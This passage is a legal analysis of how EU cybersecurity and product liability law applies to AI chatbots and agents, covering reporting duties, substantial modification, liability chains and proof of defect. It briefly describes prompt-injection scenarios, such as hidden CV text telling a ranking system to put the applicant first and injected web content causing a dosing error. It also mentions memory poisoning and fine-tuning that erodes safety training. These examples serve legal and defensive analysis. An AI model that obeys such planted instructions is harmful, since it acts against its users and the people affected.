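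ENISA does not appear to have published a count of the notifications from the first months. The Act requires it to report on trends only every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) compare the Act's reporting trigger with the US notion of "known exploited vulnerabilities". The US government publishes its list of these vulnerabilities, but the European notifications go to authorities, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the system is working.

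The reporting duty is hard to apply to prompt injection because it covers vulnerabilities rather than individual attacks. Suppose the maker of the email assistant reports in January that attackers are exploiting its tendency to follow hidden instructions. If a differently worded attack succeeds in March, it is unclear whether the company has to report again. Treating each wording as a new vulnerability would give the authorities too many reports, but treating them all as one would let a single report cover years of attacks. A more useful rule would require a new report when an attack gets past another safeguard or reaches a different kind of data.

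Reporting also requires reliable evidence that someone has exploited the weakness. When an agent forwards a file because of a hidden instruction, the log may look the same as if the user had asked for it. A company that keeps poor logs will have less to report, at least until December 2027, when the Annex I requirement to record activity applies.

### Five years of support

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must show buyers the end date, including at least the month and year, at the time of purchase.

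Five years is a long time for an AI product, since developers often retire a hosted model within a year or two. But the duty applies to the product, so the maker of an app can replace the model inside it. If another company supplies the model and withdraws it, the app's maker has to find and test a successor. The Act does not require the supplier of a hosted model that counts only as a component to keep it running.

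A manufacturer may stop fixing an old version of its software if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. Schutzwerk says that new hardware counts as an additional cost, while ordinary testing and configuration do not. If a product runs a model on the user's own computer, and a larger successor model needs a more powerful machine, the manufacturer may therefore have to keep fixing the old version.

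### When a change makes a new product

A substantial modification turns an existing product into a new one, which the manufacturer must assess again before supplying it. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product.

Even a small change to a product can be substantial if it adds a risk the manufacturer had not assessed. The European Commission's March draft guidance gives the example of a "remember me" login feature, which stores credentials that an attacker could steal. The draft does not treat adding group chats to a messaging app as substantial, because the manufacturer in that example had assessed the feature and prepared for its risks from the start. Schutzwerk's account of the July version describes the same approach.

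Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether a new model version will resist attacks as well as the old one, even if it looks like a routine update. Under the draft, the question is whether an update makes known attacks more likely to succeed, for example by weakening a safeguard, so the manufacturer has to test both versions. A company that expects to replace its model every few months could specify in its original risk assessment which tests each successor must pass. Stating only that the model may change would not be enough, because the draft's examples depend on the manufacturer having assessed the specific risks and put safeguards in place.

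Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that it could weaken the safety training of models from that year, even when the examples were harmless. A company that fine-tunes its assistant only to adjust its tone should therefore still repeat its security tests.

A new tool is more likely to count as a substantial modification. A recital reproduced by Springlex gives the example of adding an input element to an application, which requires the manufacturer to check its input. Similarly, a tool that fetches web pages gives an agent a new source of hidden instructions. The draft also describes a dashboard that displayed data from machines until an update let it control them, which is much like giving an email assistant the ability to make payments.

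| Change | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Has the same purpose and resists attacks at least as well | Follows hidden instructions more often than the risk assessment allowed |
| Fine-tune | Changes the assistant's tone and leaves its safeguards intact | Prepares an office assistant to answer patients' medical questions |
| New tool | Appears in the original assessment, with its safeguards | Lets the agent spend money or run code, a risk nobody assessed |
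| Security retraining | Only makes attacks harder | Sends users' messages to an outside filtering service for the first time |

The last row follows the draft, under which security updates are generally not substantial modifications but can be if they introduce new risks, such as reliance on another company's service.

If another company makes a substantial modification and sells the result, it becomes the manufacturer. According to Orrick, the company's duties cover only the modified parts if the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole. That limit would rarely help a company that fine-tunes a model, because changing the weights can affect anything the model does.

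The test also determines how long older products stay exempt from most of the Act. For a product sold before 11 December 2027, the manufacturer has only the reporting duties until it substantially modifies the product. Even then, according to Orrick, it need not bring the entire product into compliance. AI companies change their products so often that the exemption may not last long for them, but it gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor.

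### High-risk systems and the AI Act

Some AI products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and the latter seems to include prompt injection.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets the Act's Annex I requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer of a CV-sorting app therefore has to address attacks on the model, such as hidden text in a CV that tells the system to rank the applicant first, as well as provide good encryption and prompt updates.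 The manufacturer must show separately that the app meets Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness against errors.

The assessment of a high-risk AI product normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess the product itself, and the Cyber Resilience Act classes the product as important or critical, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the high-risk classification to avoid an outside assessment.

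If a high-risk system falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because customers use it only through a browser, its provider has to meet Article 15 directly.

### The PHP patches and the flood of AI-found flaws

An AI product also contains ordinary code, and AI has made flaws in ordinary code much easier to find. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

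That advantage did not last until the patches were ready. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before then. Looking back on "Black October", Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had found. A low number of successful attacks would not prove that it did, because the rush to patch may have prevented others.

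For manufacturers, the episode was an early test of the reporting duty, which was less than six weeks old. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat among the companies that published advisories while vendors checked their products. Under the July guidance, each manufacturer had to establish whether its product contained the flawed code, whether an attacker could reach that code, and whether anyone had exploited it in that product. It had to report the vulnerability only if all three were true. The exploitation attempts that security companies detected would not by themselves show that anyone had exploited a particular manufacturer's product.

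The number of flaws may be harder to manage than any single emergency. ENISA (2026) describes an organisation that registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using tools based on the most advanced AI models, the figure rose to about 500 a day. This is one organisation's account, and others may see much smaller increases. ENISA also reports that the open-source project curl closed its vulnerability reporting programme in January 2026 because its maintainers could not keep up with the reports, many of which were poor. The quality of reports has since improved, so maintainers have more genuine flaws to fix.

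Manufacturers cannot fix every flaw at once at that rate, and the Commission and ENISA do not expect them to. Freshfields explains that manufacturers can fix a vulnerability now, reduce its effects, accept it for a set period or postpone the repair, as long as they base the decision on risk. ENISA advises them to record the reasons, name a person responsible and set a review date. PHP's developers also had to set priorities. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports a further flaw that could let attackers run code but did not get an emergency patch.

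### Whether security agents make the Act's certificates meaningless

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that these changes undermine the Act. The paper covers agents that search for flaws in other companies' products and expressly excludes AI as the regulated product. It identifies four assumptions behind the Act: that finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know its product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that repairs keep pace with discovery.

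Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can survive the failure of the first assumption, because manufacturers can set priorities and document them, but not the failure of the other three. An unchanged product may pass every check and become easy to attack a week later because an agent has found an existing flaw. The paper puts the cost of such a search at around $100 per attempt. It also cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, for which the median time between disclosure and a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

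The time data are the best support for the argument. ENISA also warns that attackers are likely to have working exploits before fixes exist, and the PHP case came close to that. The figures exaggerate the general danger, because the sample contains only vulnerabilities for which someone developed an exploit, and for many others no one ever does.

The claim about certificates is less convincing. The manufacturer has to keep testing, updating its risk assessment and repairing flaws throughout the support period, and the Act's conformity assessment was never meant to guarantee lasting security. If an agent finds an old flaw a week after the sale, the original declaration remains accurate and the manufacturer must fix the flaw. The paper's concern that constant automated attacks will make reporting meaningless also doesn't account for the threshold in the guidance, which requires a manufacturer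 to report only exploitation it has established with reasonable certainty, not every attempt to probe its product.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes that agents should test and defend products continuously, and supports this with trials on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops such agents and would gain from a rule requiring them. More frequent automated testing is still a sensible response to faster attacks, and the existing duty to test effectively and regularly may come to require it in practice.

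The paper's distinction between what a manufacturer knows and what an attacker could soon find applies even more strongly to AI products. A manufacturer can patch a coding error in its email assistant once an agent finds it. But if someone finds a new way to mislead the assistant's model, retraining may block that attack but leave others open, so the manufacturer has to limit what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds.

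## Which AI products, companies and harms the Product Liability Directive reaches

The Product Liability Directive covers far more AI than the Cyber Resilience Act. A chatbot used only in a browser falls outside the Act but is a product under the Directive, so a person it injures can rely on strict liability. The Directive's main limits concern the kind of harm. For example, it does not cover purely financial loss.

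### Software, tools and services

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a product as any movable item, including software, electricity and the files that control machines such as 3D printers. One of its recitals, the numbered explanations before the binding articles, mentions AI systems by name. Under that recital, software counts as a product whether it is stored on the user's device, runs in the cloud or reaches customers as an online subscription. The directive covers software only if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the company doesn't charge for it.

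The recital mentions AI systems but not the models inside them. This probably matters little, because a model that one company supplies for another's product can count as a component, which under the Directive means any item "whether tangible or intangible". Doubt about whether model weights are software is therefore less of a problem under the Directive than under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose definition covers only hardware and software.

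Unlike the Act, the Directive also covers software that a company builds only for itself, once the company starts using it commercially. It treats the company as the software's manufacturer. A private hospital that wrote its own agent to sort patients by urgency could therefore be liable if a defect delayed someone's treatment and made an injury worse.

The Directive covers software supplied as an online service but not services as such, and the boundary between them is difficult to draw. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a European Law Institute paper by a group of law professors, tentatively proposes asking who mainly uses the software. Software is a product if the provider makes it available for customers to use, but the customer receives a service if the provider uses the software itself to deliver something. By this criterion, a companion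 chatbot offered to consumers is clearly a product, while an accountant who prepares tax returns with an AI model is selling a service.

Agents are harder to classify as products or services. Someone who directs a coding agent step by step is using a tool, but someone who asks an agent to organise a house move and hears back a week later looks more like a removal firm's customer. As agents need less direction, their developers may find it easier to argue that they sell a service.

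That argument would not necessarily defeat a claim, because the software behind a service can itself be a product. The European Law Institute points to *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about a defective fluid that one Danish hospital had made and another had used to treat a patient. If the same reasoning applies to software, a provider that develops its own agent could be liable as its manufacturer even though customers buy only a service. It is unclear whether the court would separate the software from the service when the software performs nearly all of it.

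### Wrong answers and the horseradish case

The recital that names AI systems also excludes information, so product liability rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". This exclusion could matter a lot for chatbots, since almost everything they produce is information.

The Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction under the 1985 directive. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

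In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper that printed advice about horseradish was not a defective product. A defect has to lie in a product's inherent characteristics, which include its presentation and use, and the advice concerned horseradish rather than the newspaper itself. The court regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The reader who sued could still bring a claim on other grounds, such as fault.

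If a chatbot gave the same advice and a user suffered the same injury, the developer would argue that the answer is information, that it concerns horseradish, not the chatbot, and that the user could have read the same words in a newspaper.

The user can reasonably reply that a chatbot produces its answer by running, whereas a newspaper carries text that a person wrote. The recital treats software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". Answering questions is also the chatbot's main function, so a tendency to give dangerous answers is hard to separate from its inherent characteristics. Under another recital, manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour are liable for its harmful behaviour.

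The Directive also treats some information as part of a product. It lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that counts as a component. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, a wrong answer could presumably make a chatbot defective in some cases.

Legal scholars differ on how far the judgment goes. Mantrov, in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, summarises it broadly as meaning that a medium is not itself defective when its contents cause damage. That reading would favour the developer of a chatbot. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, accepts the outcome but not all of the arguments. Van Staalduinen, in *European Product Liability for AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examines whether output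 can make software that advises doctors defective. The most obvious danger of such software is a wrong recommendation.

The European Law Institute treats the companion chatbot as a product but accepts that some of a program's outputs could count as a service. It also warns that causation may be hard to establish when an output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision.

The user's reading fits the text better, at least when the chatbot composed the answer itself. It is weaker when the chatbot repeats a page that someone else wrote, because it is then much closer to the newspaper. Excluding every written answer would also have the strange result that a developer could be liable for software that switched off a patient's insulin pump but not for software that told the patient to switch it off. Still, the legislators wanted the Directive to reflect recent case law and did not exempt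 AI from the information exclusion, so the developer has a serious argument until the Court of Justice rules.

This problem arises less often with agents. If an agent orders the wrong medicine or turns off the heating in winter, the harm comes from what the software did and doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing its output.

### The possible defendants

The main defendant is the manufacturer of the finished product. A company that puts its own name or trademark on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer, because buyers will assume it is responsible for the product.

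The maker of a component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. Components include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A hosted model that powers another company's app fits this description. The Cyber Resilience Act puts the duties for such an app on the app's maker, but under the Directive an injured user can also sue the model's developer directly.

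The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for components within its control, meaning those it integrated itself or consented to let someone else integrate. According to the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component.

An agent's maker is therefore responsible for the tools it builds in, but probably not for tools that a user finds online and connects through an open interface. The maker of such a tool can still be liable if the tool is a product. A catalogue of approved tools inside the agent is harder to classify, because the agent's maker has control over a tool it presents as part of the agent but not over one it only recommends.

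If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for it. The AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who could be sued under this rule. If there is no importer or authorised representative, a company that provides warehousing, packaging or dispatch can be liable, but this is of little use for software that isn't physically shipped.

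A distributor is liable as a last resort, if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule covers online platforms where consumers buy from other traders, but only if an average consumer would believe that the product came from the platform or from a trader under its control. An app store might meet that condition for some apps, depending on how it presents them.

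### Four companies behind one agent

Suppose a developer hosts a model, and a second company fine-tunes it for pharmacy work. A third company builds an agent on the fine-tuned model, and a pharmacy chain offers the agent to its customers. The agent reorders a customer's blood pressure medicine at twice the right dose, and she faints and breaks her hip.

| Company | Likely position | What could change it |
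|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Maker of a component, liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective | The agent's design caused the defect |
| Fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the modified model, if the change was substantial | The change was minor and the fine-tuner did not sell the model under its own name |
| Agent builder | Manufacturer of the finished product, liable for the model's defects as well as its own | Someone else substantially modified the agent without its consent |
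| Pharmacy chain | Distributor, liable only if it cannot name a company higher up the chain | It put its own brand on the agent |

Companies often put their own name and logo on a chatbot they bought from another company, perhaps without realising that this can make them its manufacturer under the Directive. A business does not take on this risk if it only uses an AI product internally or openly offers its customers another company's agent.

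The fine-tuner's liability depends on whether the modification was substantial. Where product safety law sets a test for this, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, the Directive adopts it. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Training a general model to handle prescriptions might well meet both conditions. The fine-tuner can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product it did not modify, but this is difficult when fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model.

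Liability also depends on whether the fine-tuner acted outside the developer's control. The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service on its own servers has arguably authorised the changes, and would then be responsible for defects they introduce. An open-weight licence that allows anyone to modify the model could also count as authorisation, but a court would probably require more specific consent, since it would be harsh to hold the developer responsible for thousands of versions it has never seen.

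A business user that is not liable under the Directive may still be liable under other laws. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a medical practice whose website chatbot had made misleading claims. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party.

### Joint liability and recourse

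The customer with the broken hip can claim the full amount from any liable company without working out each company's share of the blame. She will probably choose one with money and an office nearby. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the companies owe her, so if the agent was defective, they would have to pay in full even if it doubled the dose because of a prompt injection on a web page. Her compensation may fall if she was partly at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

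The company that pays can then recover money from the others that are liable (known as recourse). National law governs how they divide the cost. If the agent builder pays €90,000 and a court finds the model developer two-thirds responsible, the builder might recover €60,000. The companies can also agree on the division in their contracts, since the Directive's ban on excluding liability protects only the injured person.

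A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can waive by contract its right of recourse against that company. The waiver binds the manufacturer, but an injured person can still sue the software supplier directly. The supplier must have been a small or micro enterprise when it put the component on the market. Under the EU definition, that means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a start-up controlled by a large group would probably not qualify.

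The rule suits a supply chain in which a small firm sells software to a large car maker. In AI the sizes are often reversed, with a start-up building its agent on a very large company's model. The start-up is liable to the victim for the model's defects as well as its own, and the rule does not help it recover the money from the model's developer. Whether it can do so depends on national law and on a contract that the developer probably wrote.

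### Open-weight models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing software in an open repository is not in itself commercial, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't either. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does requiring users' personal data for most purposes.

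It is as uncertain under the Directive as under the Cyber Resilience Act whether an open-weight model is open-source software. This matters less under the Directive because it covers only commercial supply. A university that publishes weights with no business purpose has not placed a product on the market, even if its licence is too restrictive to count as open source.

It is much less clear whether the Directive covers models that companies give away. The European Parliament and Council use promotional giveaways as an example of commercial supply, so a developer that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software developer's guide for small businesses, tentatively reaches a similar view about free tools on a company's website. A large developer might argue that it publishes weights for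 research and earns nothing from them, but courts could reasonably consider how the release fits into its wider business.

If a company builds a non-commercial open-weight model into its own product, that company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. The company also has nobody to recover the compensation it pays from, because the Directive allows recourse only against others who are liable. If the developer released the model commercially, the injured person can sue both. Someone injured by a non-commercial model they downloaded and ran at home has nobody to sue under the Directive, unless another company's product was involved.

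### The harms that count

Only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for harms on a fixed list.

| Type of harm | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| To a person | Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that is not a medical condition |
| To property | Private property, including things also used for work | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
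| To data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used even partly for work, and data leaks |
| To finances and rights | Losses that follow from a covered harm, such as lost wages | Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy |

Psychological harm could be the most important category of harm for chatbots. To qualify, it must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or medical treatment. The European Law Institute notes that anxiety or negative feelings below this threshold do not qualify, nor do lost opportunities in life. A teenager who develops clinical depression after months of using a companion chatbot could therefore have a claim, but becoming lonelier would not be enough. If a user dies, national law determines whether relatives can claim for their own losses.

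The directive covers damage to property used for both work and private life, but not the loss of data used for both. If a defective agent overheats a freelance designer's laptop until it fails and the files on it are lost, the designer can claim for the laptop, even if it was mostly for work, and for holiday photographs. The designer can't claim for client files or for an address book that mixes friends and customers. The European Parliament and Council excluded such mixed data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

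Lost data also has to cause the owner a material loss, which it doesn't if the owner can restore the files from a backup or download them again free of charge. Small claims are easier in one respect under the new rules, because property owners no longer have to bear €500 of the loss themselves. Few people would sue over a broken phone, but an organisation might sue on behalf of thousands of owners.

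The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, which excludes much of what people fear from agents, including unauthorised payments, bad investments and missed deadlines. Whether a loss is covered can depend on how the agent causes it. If an agent destroys the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner has lost private data, and the Directive covers all the resulting material losses, arguably including the value of the coins. If the agent instead sends the coins to a stranger, the key survives and the loss is purely financial. People can still claim for excluded losses under contract law, data protection law or national rules on fault, where these apply.

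### Time limits

An injured person has three years to start a claim, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable. If an agent is built from several companies' software, finding out who made the defective part may take a while.

Claims also expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not. Since developers replace most models within a few years, the ten-year limit will probably matter more for cars and medical devices that contain AI than for chatbots.

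According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), any "substantial modification or update" after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive's recitals support this only for substantial modifications, including those resulting from an AI system's continuous learning.

### National law in December 2026

Four days before the deadline of 9 December 2026, only some EU countries have transposed the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and Germany has since joined them. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is the first full reform of the country's product liability law since 1989. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October.

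Austria is late in transposing the directive. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and public consultation closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill. The draft would cover products marketed after 8 December 2026. If parliament passes it in 2027, courts may have to decide whether it can apply to products sold in the meantime.

In its late-summer survey, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. France, Ireland, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps but had not published drafts. Some of these countries may have made progress since. The Netherlands and Slovakia already had bills in parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must implement the Directive by the same date, although it is outside the EU.

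A victim who loses out because a country is late in putting the directive into national law may be able to claim compensation from the state, under a principle the Court of Justice established in *Francovich* in 1991. That would require a second lawsuit, against the government, which few people with a modest loss would attempt.

The national laws will also differ, even though the Directive generally forbids countries to be either stricter or more lenient than its text. It does allow some choices. Finland, for example, plans to hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Other departures are harder to justify:

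- Denmark's draft makes distributors liable for damage unless they can show that they were not at fault.
- The Dutch draft, according to the law firm Covington, does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which could help people harmed by companion chatbots.
- Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for when a claimant's difficulties justify help with proof.
- The German and Slovak drafts leave out the special rule for small software suppliers. Germany's reason was that ordinary contract law already allows companies to waive recourse.

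Denmark argues that its rule concerns fault, which the Directive leaves to national law. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether Denmark is right and whether the Finnish and Swedish wording is acceptable.

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could encourage forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country whose courts suit them best. EU rules on cross-border cases limit this, because courts usually apply the law of the country where the injured person lives if the product was marketed there. Choosing another court would mainly change the procedure, including how much evidence a company has to disclose.

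## How a claimant proves that an AI system was defective

Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With an AI system, the defect is usually the hardest to prove, because the developer holds most of the evidence and nobody has settled how safe such a system has to be. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence and, in some situations, presume that the system was defective.

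### The test of defect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the injured person. Usefulness is not part of the test, so an agent that always fails to book a table is not defective for that reason alone.

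The court considers all the circumstances. The Directive lists nine, and several matter particularly for AI.

Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse. The European Union's recitals give the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and of children, who may behave unpredictably. Agents often ask users to approve their actions, and Syed and colleagues list "approval fatigue" among the weaknesses of this safeguard. A manufacturer should therefore expect some users to approve a dangerous action without reading the request.

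The court also considers whether the product can keep learning or acquire new features after the sale. Most models' weights do not change during use, but many agents store a memory of earlier sessions. Syed and colleagues warn that this memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next, so an agent that was safe at first may become dangerous months later.

Other products matter if people can be expected to use them with the agent. A company that sells a home agent has to consider what the agent could do with a door lock or a storage drive. A web page is information and probably not a product, so it may not count here, but reading web pages is plainly a foreseeable use of an agent.

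Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements also count in deciding whether a product is defective. The European Union gives failure to meet them as one example of how a vulnerability can make a product defective. Because this is only an example, a vulnerability could also make a hosted chatbot defective even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the chatbot.

If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court takes into account any failure to do so. The European Union gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a filter sold to block prompt injections is similar.

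Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. If the manufacturer still controls the product after that, courts use the expectations at the time that control ends. A hosted agent stays under its maker's control, so the maker has to keep meeting safety expectations as they rise.

For products that are expected to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court can find a product defective because others from the same series were. The EU Court of Justice established this in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights, so one patient's proof that a medical AI system was defective could help many others.

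### One bad output or the whole system

The Directive does not settle whether a court should judge an AI system by the failure that harmed the claimant or by its overall record, and no court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system. Suppose an agent that tidies household files handles ten million requests a year and wrongly destroys files in 200 of them. A user who lost files will want the court to look at what the agent did to her, while the agent's maker will want it to consider the other 9,999,800 requests.

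If one bad output is enough to prove a defect, all 200 users win. The maker then effectively insures its users against every covered harm the agent causes, however reliable the agent is on average. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, somewhat supports this view, because the number of other bottles that stayed intact is irrelevant.

Gerhard Wagner explains in *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme* (2026), an expert opinion for the Bundestag, that under German case law manufacturers cannot escape liability for a manufacturing defect by showing that it was impossible to discover. This applies even though no quality control catches every faulty item. If courts treated bad AI outputs like faulty bottles, AI developers could not use that defence either.

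However, an AI model produces bad outputs with the same weights as good ones, so a bad output is not a departure from the design in the way a faulty bottle is. The public probably also accepts that AI systems sometimes make mistakes.

If the court judges defectiveness by the system's error rate, the 200 users win or lose together. The court must decide whether destroying files once in 50,000 requests is acceptable, and the Directive sets no acceptable rate. Claimants need test results and incident counts that usually only the maker has. Under this test, someone harmed by a rare error in an otherwise safe system gets nothing, which fits poorly with the Directive's aim of dividing the risks of technology fairly.

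An average can also hide a group for whom the product is much more dangerous, such as people who speak a dialect the model often misunderstands. Averages are even less informative about attacks, because attackers repeat whatever works.

Courts could avoid much of the statistics by comparing the system with a careful human. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a similar test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) for computers that take over people's tasks. Judges know the standard from negligence cases. But the standard would count against an agent that makes a few strange errors, even if the agent makes far fewer errors overall than a person. It would also excuse common human errors that software could easily avoid, such as confusing two files with similar names.

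Comparing the agent with a rival is more practical, but under the Directive a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or because its maker later releases an improved version. Without this rule, every agent except the safest could be defective. Claimants can still use a rival as evidence of what is possible. If three competing agents ask before permanently deleting a folder, the maker of a fourth will struggle to argue that the public cannot expect an agent to do so.

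Courts will probably combine these approaches, since they have to consider all the circumstances. For agents, the most workable starting point is the design of the whole product. A judge cannot easily decide what rate of misread web pages is acceptable, but can decide whether an agent should be able to destroy files without asking, or whether it should keep deleted files for 30 days. Assessing the design requires fewer statistics and shows developers how to avoid liability.

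It works less well for a chatbot that only answers questions, because its safety depends mostly on the model. If the Directive covers wrong answers, a court would find it hard to avoid considering the chatbot's error rate. Wagner thinks the Directive does not cover them, even when a chatbot's medical advice injures someone.

### Getting the evidence

A claimant can obtain disclosure under the Directive only after suing and presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the European Union, defendants may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence. For example, a developer might have to turn thousands of log entries into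 a readable account of one session.

For an AI product, the most useful evidence is the record of the model's inputs and actions, the instructions its maker gave it, and the results of the maker's safety tests. An expert could learn little from the weights alone, but could learn more by running the same version again, repeating the request a hundred times and counting the failures. However, the developer may have retired that version before the expert can test it.

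Claimants cannot use this right to evidence against third parties. Wagner thinks a right to evidence from product safety authorities would have been an obvious addition, since manufacturers have to report safety problems to them. A claimant who wants a report about an exploited vulnerability has to ask the manufacturer for its copy. The developer of the model inside an agent is also a third party unless the claimant sues it, which is a good reason to sue both the developer and the agent's manufacturer.

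Defendants can ask for evidence too, so a user may have to hand over settings, chat history or records from other devices.

Courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees documents or attends hearings. German business groups consider this insufficient. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the country's chambers of industry and commerce object that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and forces companies to prepare extensive documentation. Wagner considers general objections to disclosure pointless now that the EU has decided, but agrees that secrets need better protection. Wagner recommends a procedure in which only the judge and neutral people, such as experts, see the secret material.

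Allowing an expert, but not the claimant, to see the evidence would benefit AI developers, since details of their safeguards could help attackers as well as competitors. Claimants would then have to rely on the expert's account.

Germany's federal government estimated that disclosure would cost companies a total of about €26,000 a year and the state courts about €35,000. A few expert reports on AI systems could cost more than that. The estimate assumed 30 minutes of court time for each case with a disclosure request, which the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, called obviously too low.

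The right to disclosure covers only claims under the new product liability rules. Wagner notes that it apparently does not extend to negligence claims against the same manufacturer. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

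### What the court presumes

Even with disclosure, a claimant may be unable to prove how an AI system failed. The Directive therefore contains several rebuttable presumptions, which a court applies unless the defendant disproves them.

| What happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
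| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

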